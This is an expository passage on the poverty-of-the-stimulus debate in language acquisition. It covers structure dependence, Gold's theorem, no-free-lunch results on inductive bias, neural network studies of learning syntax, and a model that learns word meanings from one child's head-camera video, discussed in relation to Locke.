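Both rules give the same result for the first statement because it contains only one auxiliary, but the second statement contains two. The first "is" belongs to "who is tall", a clause inside the subject that says which man is meant, and the second belongs to the main clause, which says that he is happy. Moving the first "is" produces a string that every English speaker rejects.

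The rule that English speakers follow is structure-dependent, meaning that it depends on how words group into phrases, while the other rule depends only on word order. Changing "first" to "second" would not fix the other rule, because a subject can contain any number of auxiliaries, as in "The man who is taller than the man who is short is happy."

Chomsky argued that a child who had heard only simple questions would find the word-order rule simpler and adopt it. The child would then make mistakes like the one in the table, but according to Dupre, nobody ever observes them. Chomsky also claimed that a person might go through much of life without hearing a question that decides between the rules. If so, children must already expect grammatical rules to depend on structure.

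The word-order rule is less simple than it looks. As Scholz and Pullum mention in passing, a learner needs the notions of a sentence and a subject to follow it, because the rule is to put "is" at the front of the sentence, before the subject. A child who can find the subject of "The man who is tall is happy" has already grouped the first five words together. That child may find it just as easy to move the verb that follows the subject.

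### What children say and what they hear

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested the prediction on thirty children aged three to five. They used prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the man who is running is bald" to get the children to ask questions. According to Scholz and Pullum, no child said "Is the man who running is bald?"

The children did make other mistakes, which a second experiment investigated. A common one is to say the auxiliary twice, as in "Is the crocodile who's hot is eating?" A doubled "is" alone does not show which rule the child used, because the extra word could be a copy of either auxiliary. Crain and Nakayama concluded from their experiments that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules". A third experiment found that the children's rules did not depend on the meaning of the noun phrases, which is evidence against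 the idea that children first group words by what they stand for and then build their grammar on those groups.

The experiment is good evidence that children of this age do not use the word-order rule, but weaker evidence about why. At two to seven million words a year, a child has heard between 6 and 21 million words by age three, so even the youngest children in the study had had plenty of chances to learn. Scholz and Pullum similarly argue that the finding supports an inborn principle only if nothing else explains it better.

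Much of the later argument was about how often children hear the deciding sentences. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the claim that such sentences are very rare. They found relevantly similar ones in a range of sources, including spoken English and some material meant for fairly young children. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied the same year that children must hear these sentences often enough to learn the rule by the age at which they get it right, so finding examples was not enough. They compared how often children hear the evidence for this rule and for another piece of English grammar mastered at about the same age, and argued that the deciding questions were far too rare by that measure.

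It is hard to dispute that the exact type in the table is rare. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020), in *Teaching the unlearnable*, cite a search by Brian MacWhinney of about three million utterances addressed to children, which found one example. If an utterance averages five words, a child who hears 10 to 35 million words by the age of five hears two to seven million utterances. At the rate MacWhinney found, many children would hear one or two such questions and some would hear none. One example is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the search gives little reason to think that children learn from hearing their parents ask such questions.

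A yes/no question with a clause inside its subject is direct evidence, an example of the construction children have to learn. Children hear much more indirect evidence, examples of related constructions. MacWhinney found hundreds of questions like "Where is the dog that you like?" That question has only one auxiliary, so it fits both rules, but it shows that a phrase containing a clause, "the dog that you like", can replace "the dog".

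Ambridge and colleagues think that children may need nothing more. They propose that a child who hears "Is the bird cleaning?" and "Is the fish swimming?" forms a pattern with gaps, "Is [thing] [action]ing?", and that phrases like "the cow who's small" give the child another pattern, "the [thing] who's [property]". A phrase of this second form also names a thing, so it can fill the [thing] gap in the question, and the child can ask "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" without having heard such a question. The child doesn't move any words, and so doesn't have to choose between two rules for moving them. In recordings of twelve children aged two and three, the researchers found roughly 1,300 questions like "Is the bird cleaning?", but only 17 phrases of the closest matching form with "who" or "that", such as "you're the one who's giving everybody colds".

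Ambridge and colleagues tested the idea on 122 children aged between four and six. All the children practiced simple questions. Half also practiced phrases like "the bird who's sad", and the other half practiced "the sad bird". The first group doubled the auxiliary less often and did better on the first test question, but overall they were no better at producing the complex questions. The researchers describe the attempt as largely unsuccessful, because many of the children could already form such questions. The proposal remains possible but unproved. It also requires the child to treat "the crocodile who's hot" as a single unit that can fill the gap, so the mind still has something to contribute.

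In *Child language acquisition*, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) reviewed structure dependence and four other problems that nativists had used universal grammar to solve, and argued that universal grammar does not help with any of them. Researchers have also trained neural networks on text without the questions that would distinguish between the possible rules, to see which rule the networks would follow.

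### Gold's theorem

Nativists draw a more general argument from a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner that receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. The learner knows that the language belongs to a certain class. It receives only genuine sentences, and every sentence of the language eventually appears, but the learner is never told that a string is not a sentence. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right grammar and never changes its guess again. It must do this for every language in the class, however the sentences are ordered or repeated. Gold called this identification in the limit.

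In a series of toy languages, the only sentences are "It is very cold", "It is very very cold" and so on. Language 1 allows one "very", Language 2 up to two, and Language 3 up to three. Each language is finite. A learner that knew the language was one of these could always guess that the limit was the largest number of "very"s it had heard in a sentence so far. Once it had heard the longest sentence, its guess would be right and would never change.

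Now add one infinite language, which sets no limit on the number of "very"s. No learner can identify every language in this enlarged class. To see why, suppose that some learner succeeds on all the finite ones, and feed it sentences as follows:

1. Repeat "It is very cold" until the learner guesses Language 1. It must do so eventually, because this could be the whole of the language.
2. Bring in "It is very very cold" and repeat both sentences until the learner guesses Language 2, as it eventually must.
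3. Bring in the next longest sentence, and continue in the same way without end.

This procedure presents every sentence of the unlimited language, so the learner should settle on that language, but instead it changes its guess infinitely many times. A learner could avoid this by guessing the unlimited language early, but then it would fail on a finite one. Every sentence of a finite language also belongs to the unlimited one, so the learner would never see evidence that its guess was too broad. The same reasoning applies to any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

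Gold also proved that a learner can succeed on a huge range of classes of languages if it is told which strings are not sentences. So the difficulty comes from learning from positive examples alone, which is roughly the position nativists think children are in.

Children do learn languages, so at least one of Gold's assumptions must be false of them. A nativist can say that the class of languages is smaller than Gold assumed, because children are born unable to consider most of the languages he included. Scholz and Pullum reply that inborn principles cannot solve the whole problem, because it also arises for facts that differ between languages. English speakers can add "-ish" to almost any noun, including new ones, to make words like "chatroomish". But the examples a child has heard also fit a narrower rule, that "-ish" attaches only to nouns beginning with certain letters. Nobody is born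 knowing how an English suffix works, so children must have some way of learning the right rule from examples. Scholz and Pullum ask why they could not learn syntax the same way.

One candidate is learning from probabilities. Gold's learner gains nothing from noticing that a sentence has never turned up, since it may still turn up later. But suppose that one sentence in eight in the unlimited language has more than three "very"s. The chance of hearing 100 sentences in a row from that language with no more than three is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000. A learner that hears such a run has a strong reason to prefer Language 3, even though no one has told it that a longer sentence is wrong.

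A second change is to relax the definition of success. Gold required the learner to reach exactly the right grammar, whatever the order of the sentences. In "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard idea in computer science, the learner only has to be very likely to reach a grammar that is nearly right. This suits children better than Gold's standard, since English speakers need not agree on every sentence to speak the same language.

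With these changes, Gold's proof no longer applies, but the learner must still assume that what it hears is a fair sample, and it must have some set of grammars to compare. Scholz and Pullum also report the philosopher Hilary Putnam's result that for any learning machine, one can define a regularity that it will never discover. So a learner does need some restriction, but Gold's theorem does not show that the restriction is specific to language.

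### Conclusions of different strength

Ramsey and Stich distinguish three conclusions that people draw from the poverty of the stimulus:

| Level | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Minimal nativism | The child has an inborn learning mechanism that is "strongly biased in favor of certain grammars and against others" |
| Anti-empiricism | These biases do not fit even "a very generous characterization of the empiricist mind" |
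| Rationalism | The biases are specific to language and give the child information about what all human languages share |

The argument for minimal nativism needs few assumptions. The speech a child has heard by the time it learns its language fits indefinitely many grammars, most of which would give wrong results for new sentences. Children in the same community still come to make essentially the same judgments, so something must steer them toward one grammar. Ramsey and Stich note that a video recorder or a puppy exposed to the same speech does not acquire a grammar. Scholz and Pullum quote a passage in which Chomsky argued that denying that language is innate means seeing no difference between his granddaughter, a rabbit and a rock. This comparison supports minimal nativism at most, since it shows only that the child has something that rabbits and rocks lack.

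Quine was replying to this level of the argument when he cheerfully accepted innate equipment, and Ramsey and Stich agree that even the staunchest empiricist would accept inborn biases. An empiricist can therefore accept an argument that stops at minimal nativism. Locke could have accepted such a bias too, provided it was a tendency of the mind and not a truth the mind knows.

Ramsey and Stich reconstruct an argument for anti-empiricism in which a competent scientist takes the child's place. The scientist receives the same speech as the child and may use any method of reasoning that an empiricist would allow, including statistics, imaginative hypotheses and a preference for simple theories. She may not learn the language herself, because she would then have a speaker's judgments to use as evidence. She can think of the right grammar, but also of many wrong ones that fit the data. If she can't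 pick out the right one with these methods, and children still find it, then children must have something that no empiricist theory of the mind provides.

The argument depends on pairs of grammars that are equally simple and agree on everyday speech but differ on sentences that children rarely hear. Ramsey and Stich give an example from the linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot: "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max." Here "the one" can mean "the story" or "the funny story". Hornstein and Lightfoot compare two grammars, one of which wrongly excludes the second meaning, and they think it very unlikely that every child hears evidence on the point. Ramsey and Stich call this stage of the argument "very much hostage to the linguistic facts", because it fails if the evidence is common or one of the grammars is simpler.

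The third level is what nativism about language has meant since Chomsky. (It is also called "rationalism", a name philosophers also use for the view that reason reveals truths about the world that experience cannot.) Chomsky defended it as the best explanation available because nobody had made another substantive proposal. That argument weakens once somebody does. The argument also has to show that the bias serves language alone. In the case of yes/no questions, the bias might be a general tendency to group things into larger units. Chomsky's own review of Skinner quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, who found hidden organization in sentences and in other sequences of movement.

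Someone can reject this third level without going back to Locke or Skinner. Scholz and Pullum say that opponents of linguistic nativism can accept inborn senses, perhaps even ones specialized for speech, and inborn general methods of computation. They don't have to believe that complex ideas are built from simple ones, or that learning means copying how often things occur. A child might use the frequencies in what it hears to work out patterns that no single sentence displays.

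## Why every learner needs a bias, and where a neural network gets one

Any finite set of examples fits more than one pattern, so every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this with an invented word. Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner biased toward shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and one biased toward color will conclude that it means "blue object". Locke's child has the same problem on hearing milk called "white", since the word could mean the color or the drink.

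### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether its color is bright and whether it reeks. These features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

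Suppose the learner tries six kinds and dislikes them all. Only four of the 256 rules fit this experience. They agree about the six bowls and differ about the two that the learner hasn't tried, which we can take to be the hot, bright ones:

| Remaining rule | Hot, bright, doesn't reek | Hot, bright, reeks |
|---|---|---|
| A | not tasty | not tasty |
| B | not tasty | tasty |
| C | tasty | not tasty |
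| D | tasty | tasty |

For each untried bowl, two of the rules predict "tasty" and two predict "not tasty", so a learner with no preference among the rules can only guess.

Most people would bet on rule A, expecting the next bowl to be bad because all six so far were. But that assumes that untried bowls resemble tried ones, and the six bowls don't support this assumption, because rule D fits them just as well. A seventh bowl would reduce the four rules to two, and those two would disagree about the eighth. The learner would need a preference among the rules until it had tried all eight bowls, and then it would have nothing left to predict. A child can never hear every sentence of a language, because a language has no longest sentence and so has infinitely many.

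The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias cannot generalize from the cases it has seen to new ones. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved related results, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Whatever a learner predicts for the last two bowls, it will be completely right under one of the four rules, half right under two and completely wrong under one. Its error averages one half across the four rules, and so does that of every other learning method, including one that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen.

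Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some people, that all learning methods are equally good. They reject it because the average treats all 256 rules as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every rule is equally likely, six bowls carry no information about the other two. They do accept that no method that takes in only data can succeed in every possible situation, so every such method has a bias.

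*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) adds that real-world problems are very different from rules drawn at random from all possible ones. Almost any large table of random labels has no pattern, so the shortest program that reproduces it is about as long as the table. Real data can usually be compressed a great deal. A learner biased toward simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems, although it would do no better than chance on average over all conceivable ones.

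The oatmeal example refutes the strong blank slate. A mind with no bias might be able to remember six bowls, but it would have no basis for predicting the seventh. This follows from logic, so no experiment on children or neural networks could overturn it.

Engineers still describe their systems as blank slates. DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go "starting *tabula rasa*", with no human games to study. Marcus (2018) objects in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that its programmers had built in the rules of the game, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and layers that detect the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board.

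### When two rules fit equally well

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows exactly where the bias comes in. For two competing rules, A and D, it reads:

P(A | data) / P(D | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | D)] × [P(A) / P(D)]

The left side is the odds on A against D after the learner has seen the data. The first factor on the right compares how well the two rules predicted the data, and the second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the learner saw any data. Rules A and D both predicted six bad bowls with certainty, so the first factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that began by thinking A nine times as likely as D will still think so. Similarly, the two rules for forming English questions both predict "Is the man happy?", so no number of questions like that can favor either rule.

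The prior still matters when the rules predict the data differently. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) calculated both factors for several grammars of simple English sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". One grammar groups words into phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. Another builds sentences from left to right and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. A third lists every sentence pattern in the data. They kept only the 120 patterns that the first two grammars share, and set the prior to penalize a grammar for each extra symbol and rule.

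| Grammar | Prior (log) | Fit to data (log) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| Left to right | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| List | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |

The numbers are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and a number closer to zero is better. The list fits the data best, but it is very long. The left-to-right grammar scores 23 better than the phrase grammar on fit but 252 worse on simplicity, because it needs 63 rules and the phrase grammar needs only 38. A preference for short descriptions, which is useful for many things besides language, is enough here to favor the phrase grammar.

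A preference for simplicity can explain why a learner would choose a phrase grammar, but not how it came to consider one, and this limit of the calculation matters to nativists. The researchers wrote these grammars by hand, so the imaginary learner starts with a phrase grammar among its options. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) point this out about a similar earlier study by Amy Perfors and colleagues.

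### Hard limits and soft preferences

A bias can be a hard limit, which excludes a rule altogether, or a soft preference, which puts it at a disadvantage. In Bayes' formula, a hard limit gives the rule a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because zero times anything is zero. A soft preference gives the rule a low prior probability, which strong evidence can raise.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the difference with the problem of drawing a curve through some points. One way to avoid needlessly wiggly curves is to allow only straight lines, but this fails if the points really do lie on a curve. Wilson's alternative is to allow terms in x, x², x³ and so on up to a high power, and to charge more for using the higher ones:

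loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Here wⱼ is the weight on the term xʲ. If the points lie on a line, a line minimizes the combined error and penalty. If they lie on a curve, the better fit of a curve outweighs the added penalty. At every amount of data Wilson tried, this method did as well as or better than a low-power curve and a high-power curve with no penalty.

Chomsky proposed that children learning to form questions never consider rules based on word order alone, which would be a hard limit. A soft preference against such rules, if strong enough, would lead to the same behavior in children learning English, because nothing they hear favors the word-order rule. Children would behave differently under the two proposals only if they met a language whose questions did follow a word-order rule. Evidence that children get English questions right therefore cannot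 show that their bias is a hard limit.

### The past-tense network of 1986

Researchers learned where to look for hidden biases from an early dispute about neural networks. Young English speakers often say "went" at first, later say "goed", and then return to "went". Many psychologists took "goed" as a sign that the child had found a rule for adding "-ed". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. The network had only adjustable connections and no stated rule, but it went through a similar sequence. It got irregular verbs right, then gave some of them regular endings, then got them right again.

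Two 1988 critiques, one by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince and the other by Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever, argued that the network's results came largely from how Rumelhart and McClelland had prepared its input. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The mistakes began when the new verbs were added. Pinker and Prince replied that children's vocabularies show no such jump in regular verbs at the age when they start saying "goed".

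The critics also objected to how the network received its words. Rumelhart and McClelland coded each verb as a set of features, each describing a sound together with the sounds on either side of it. Lachter and Bever argued that this choice of features supplied distinctions that the past tense depends on, so the network did not have to discover them. Marcus cites both critiques as demonstrations that the format in which a learner represents its data is never neutral. The critiques showed that the network's success was due partly to the coding and the training schedule, not that it had failed to learn. The same question, how much of the success is due to such choices, arises for any network that seems to learn a language from nothing.

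### Tokenizer, attention and position

In a modern language model, the tokenizer codes the input. It cuts text into tokens before training starts, usually by joining characters that often occur together. If it cuts "walked" and "jumped" just before "-ed", the model receives the shared ending as a separate token. If each word is a single token, the model has to learn the connection from how the words are used. There is less evidence about how such choices affect grammar than about the other sources of bias. In the experiments on questions, Ahuja and colleagues used whole words as tokens, so their networks never had to find word boundaries, as a child listening to continuous speech must.

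The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's parts, is another source of bias. A transformer's attention mechanism relates distant words as directly as neighboring ones. It calculates a weight for each of the other words available to it and mixes information from them in those proportions. But the mixing itself ignores word order, which is all that distinguishes "the nurse feeds the child" from "the child feeds the nurse". Designers therefore add a position code, a set of numbers that marks each word's place, and the network has to learn what the numbers imply about distance.

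Transformers still have a bias toward nearby words. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, found that transformers and LSTMs, an older design, have more difficulty with languages in which the last few symbols are a poor guide to the next. This bias toward information locality suits English. According to Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, 95 percent of the subject-verb pairs in English Wikipedia have no noun of the opposite number between subject and verb that could mislead a learner. People plausibly share the bias because their memory of earlier words fades.

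A transformer's memory of its input doesn't fade, so its preference needs another explanation. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) suggest that the preference comes from predicting text from left to right, because they found no sign of it in a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They note that the two models also differ in other ways, including their position codes.

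### Changing one part at a time

The surest way to find out what a part of a network contributes is to change only that part. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2018 with recurrent networks that turned English statements into questions. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. One network processed the statement, and a second produced the question.

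The training set contained no questions with a clause inside the subject, the only questions on which the two rules differ. The networks saw such subjects only in statements, which they had to copy. In the test, they had to turn a statement like "My walrus that will eat can giggle" into a question. A network that followed the phrase-based rule would begin its question with "can", and one that followed the word-order rule would begin with "will". The researchers looked only at this first word, because the networks rarely got the whole question right.

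They trained 1,200 networks, a hundred copies of each of six designs on each of two versions of the language. One design, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, mostly followed the phrase-based rule. A GRU has a mechanism that controls what the network retains from one word to the next. The same design without attention followed the word-order rule almost every time, and so did most of the LSTMs. The simplest networks showed little preference for either rule. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, summarize the study as showing that recurrent networks learn the word-order rule, but their summary leaves out the GRU with attention, which mostly followed the phrase-based rule.

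The 2020 study traced part of the difference to whether a network's internal values are bounded, which has no obvious connection with grammar. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, whereas one of an LSTM's internal states has no bound. When the researchers added a bound to the LSTM, its typical rate of choosing the main-clause auxiliary rose from 5 to 43 percent. When they removed the bound from the GRU, its rate fell from 78 to 54 percent. They suspect that unbounded values make it easier for a network to count words, and so to follow a rule based on word order.

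The networks also had to put sentences into the present tense. The correct version of "my zebra by the yaks swam" is "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will produce "swim". Every network that processed sentences word by word made this mistake. Some of them had done well on questions, so that success had not come from a general preference for phrases.

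Only one design passed both tests, scoring 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on verbs. The researchers gave it the correct phrase structure of every sentence and arranged its computations to follow that structure. When they gave the same design a uniform structure that ignored the real phrases, its scores fell to 5 and 7 percent. An ordinary recurrent network given text with the correct phrases marked by brackets did not pass both tests either. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do, at least from text alone, may require syntactic structure in the learner.

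This result supports nativism more than any other in the series, but training data could still override the preference. When the data followed the word-order rule, the same design learned that rule perfectly.

### The same sentences with a different objective

All these networks had the same objective, to produce the right output for a given input. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the English question data from the 2020 study to test whether a different objective would lead to a different rule. A typical training example has the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a marker indicating that a question should follow, and the question "does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" It has 21 tokens, counting punctuation and the marker. Under the earlier objective, the loss covers only the ten tokens of the question, while under the language modeling objective it covers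 all 21, so the network also has to learn to predict the statement.

The researchers compared five objectives, and nearly all the networks scored close to 100 percent on familiar kinds of sentence. On the withheld questions, the language models chose the correct first word about 75 percent of the time on average, and some of the five copies chose it every time. The next best objective, which predicts from left to right but counts errors only in the output, reached 60 percent in a deeper network. A recurrent network also learned the phrase-based rule with the language modeling objective but not with the earlier one, so the effect did not depend on the transformer design.

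The result weakens the conclusion that a learner needs built-in syntactic structure, since these networks had none. But it doesn't show that networks learn as reliably as children. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study never followed the word-order rule, while these networks averaged 75 percent and varied from copy to copy.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the phrase-based rule is part of the simplest account of whole sentences, even if the word-order rule looks simpler for questions alone. For example, a network that only has to copy the statement "my walrus by the yaks does read" can take "does" from the input. A language model has to predict "does" instead of "do" before the word appears, so it needs to use the subject, "walrus", and not the nearest noun, "yaks". Training on statements could therefore teach it about phrases. The results of the 2018 study fit this explanation, since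 all six designs chose the main-clause auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects.

A network can also have more than one preference, and the balance between them can change during training. Partway through training, one of the transformers got only 30 percent of the withheld questions right. The researchers switched off different attention components and found one part of the network that scored 100 percent by itself and another that scored zero, as the word-order rule would. Both kinds of part remained for most of the training, although the whole network behaved increasingly like the first.

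### The optimizer and the choice of data

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also introduces a bias. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 1 and the correct answer 2, so any weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, the usual procedure raises them equally and stops at 1 and 1. Given the new inputs 1 and 0, the model then answers 1. If the weights had started at 2 and 0, they would already have fit the example, and the model would have answered 2. The training data supports both answers equally, so the result depends on the starting weights and the method of adjustment.

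The rule a large network learns can also depend on how it is trained. McCoy and colleagues found that changing the size of the weight adjustments could change which rule a network followed, and so could changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. It is still uncertain how much of a large network's bias comes from its optimizer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents evidence that a preference for simple functions is already part of deep networks, but leaves open whether the optimizer adds useful biases. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights favor simple continuations of number sequences even before training, so the optimizer cannot be the source of that preference.

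The choice of training data can determine which rule a network learns, although the data is by definition not an inductive bias. Ahuja and colleagues trained two language models on 50,000 sentences each, one on a set with 120 sentence patterns and the other on a set with 12. The model trained on 120 patterns almost always made verbs agree with their subjects, while the other showed no preference between the subject and the nearest noun. Since both sets were the same size, the variety of patterns made the difference. With only 12 patterns, a phrase grammar offers too little benefit to justify its complexity.

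Earlier training can also bias later learning. Ahuja and colleagues started their networks from random weights because a model already trained on ordinary text may bring a preference for phrases to a new task. Children could also acquire a bias from experience, if what they learn from simple sentences guides how they interpret harder ones.

### Whether the bias has to be about language

The oatmeal proof shows that a learner must have some bias, but not which one. Marcus cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that the algorithms in his formula for cognition cannot be zero. He cites 1992 work by Stuart Geman and colleagues to show the same for the formats that represent information. He offers no such theorem for inborn knowledge, and instead argues for it from studies of infants and animals. The oatmeal proof does not rule out a learner like Locke's newborn, who has faculties but no ideas.

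The bias also doesn't have to come from the subject the learner is studying. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed to recognize pictures. The networks still found the true labels easier to learn than random ones. Their general preference for simple patterns was useful even on data that had nothing in common with the pictures they were designed for.

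The proof does not show whether children's bias is of this general kind or specific to grammar. Marcus, who argues that a good deal is inborn, says nobody knows how much of it is tied to particular subjects such as language.

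## Can word meanings be learned without the experience they name?

Locke made two claims about naming that researchers can now test. The first is that a child learns a name by hearing it while perceiving the thing. The second is that words cannot give a simple idea, such as the look of scarlet, to someone who lacks the sense for it. Researchers can test the first by training a neural network on what a child sees and hears, and the second by studying people born blind and language models trained only on text.

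### The blind man and the trumpet

Locke bases the second claim on how definitions work. They list the parts of an idea, and a simple idea has no parts (III.iv.7). He adds that words are only sounds, and that a sound can bring another idea to mind only if the hearer already has that idea and has connected it with the sound (III.iv.11).

Locke gives the example of a studious blind man who had questioned his books and friends about light and colors. One day the man announced that he understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked him what it was, he said it was "like the sound of a trumpet". Locke thinks anyone who hopes to get a simple idea from a definition will end up with the same sort of understanding.

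Locke makes two concessions. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can get closer to its taste by hearing which familiar tastes it resembles, though he says the resulting idea will still be very different from the real taste. And words can teach a complex idea to anyone who already has the simple ideas that make it up. A blind man can learn what a statue is, because touch has given him the idea of shape, but he can't learn what a picture is. A sighted person who has never seen a rainbow can learn the word from a description of its shape and the order of its colors, but a blind person can't.

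### One child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fairly general learner could learn names by pairing words with images. A child wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours in that period. The video contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, totaling about 225,000 words.

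Their model has two parts. A vision encoder turns each frame into a vector, a list of numbers. It had already learned to process images from this child's video alone. A language encoder gives every word a vector and averages the vectors of the words in an utterance. The word vectors start out random, so "ball" is no closer to a picture of a ball than to a picture of a cat.

Training moves the vectors of a frame and the utterance that went with it closer together, and moves mismatched ones apart. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula for one frame in a batch:

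loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … ) ]

Here s₁ is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, s₂ and the rest are its similarities to the other utterances in the batch, and τ is a constant set at 0.07. If a batch has four utterances and the frame is equally similar to all of them, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is about 1.39. If the similarity to the right utterance rises to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.3, the fraction is about 0.85 and the loss falls to 0.16. The same calculation also runs in the other direction, from each utterance to the frames.

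If adults say "ball" in many situations and a ball is in view more often than chance would predict, the word's vector moves toward the vectors of frames with balls in them, even if no single pairing of word and frame is informative.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, and took the picture whose vector was most similar to the word's as its answer. One set of pictures came from frames of the child's own video and covered 22 everyday words. The other showed 64 kinds of object on a plain white background, much like the pictures in laboratory studies of infants. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either set.

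| Training | Child's own surroundings | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the speech that went with them | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Frames and speech randomly re-paired | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Matching speech, but an untrained vision encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The second row is the best evidence for Locke's first claim. That model received the same frames and speech, lacking only the information about which frames went with which speech, and it learned almost nothing.

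The second column shows that the success was limited. The child's model performed comparably to CLIP only on images from the child's own surroundings, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as doing so on images from outside the recording. On the plain pictures, CLIP was almost perfect, while the child's model scored above 50 percent on only 16 of the 64 words.

One of the model's failures illustrates the problem Locke left open with "white" and "milk". The adults in the recordings mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, so the model associated "hand" with sand. Pairing alone cannot separate things that often appear together. A child can also see what a parent points at, or assume that stuff already called "sand" is unlikely to have a second name.

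The model learned the word "stairs" in a way that departs from Locke's account of abstraction. Its vector for the word was close to two separate groups of frames, one of indoor wooden stairs and one of a blue flight outdoors. The model could apply the word to both without first reducing them to a single common appearance.

### What the design supplied

The model started with more than random numbers. The transcripts marked where each word began and ended. The child aimed the camera, so the frames tended to show whatever had the child's attention. The model was trained on the same recordings many times. The training objective also builds in the assumption that what people say is related to what is in view.

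Apart from the word boundaries, none of this is specific to language, and none of it is an idea in Locke's sense. It is closer to his faculties, with the vision encoder corresponding to perception, the weights to retention, and the similarity score to comparison. Vong and colleagues conclude that stronger biases, such as the assumption that each thing has one name, are not essential for making real progress on word learning, but they allow that such biases may still help. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who did not take part, made a similarly limited claim in the Science News article *How do babies learn words?*, saying that infants may not need much specialized equipment to *begin* learning words.

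Vong and Lake later used automatic transcription to extend the work to all three children in the same collection of recordings. On 41 everyday words, the best models for each child scored 51, 43 and 49 percent. The researchers suspect that the lowest score reflects fewer useful pairings, because the parents in that child's recordings often discussed something out of view. Training on about three and a half times as much data from the first child raised the score on the original test only to 63.2 percent. The test may limit the score as much as the model does, since CLIP scored only 66.7 percent on it.

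*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn names from a single pass through the video in its original order, so the repeated passes are not necessary. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model with another preset condition, a bias toward objects. The model picks out possible objects in the frames around an utterance, follows them from frame to frame, and lets the utterance match any of them. This raised its score by 2.6 percentage points on a 15-word version of the test. A bias toward objects seems useful, but at this stage of learning the model could achieve most of its score without it.

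### How often people talk about what a child can see

Naming lessons of the kind Locke described are a small part of what children hear. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 325 hours of speech recorded around 19 children. They used the image-text model CLIP to score how well each utterance fitted what the child's camera showed, and checked that people could more easily match high-scoring utterances to their frames. Only 12.6 percent of adult utterances fitted well, though the share was nearer 8 percent in some families and nearer 16 in others. Much of the rest was about absent things, as in "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows".

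Even if only a small share of the utterances a child hears fit the scene, the total can still be large. A child who hears two million words a year, at five words per utterance, hears 400,000 utterances. If one in eight fits the scene, the child hears about 50,000 fitting utterances a year. Vong and colleagues estimate that a model can learn many early words from ten to a hundred natural examples.

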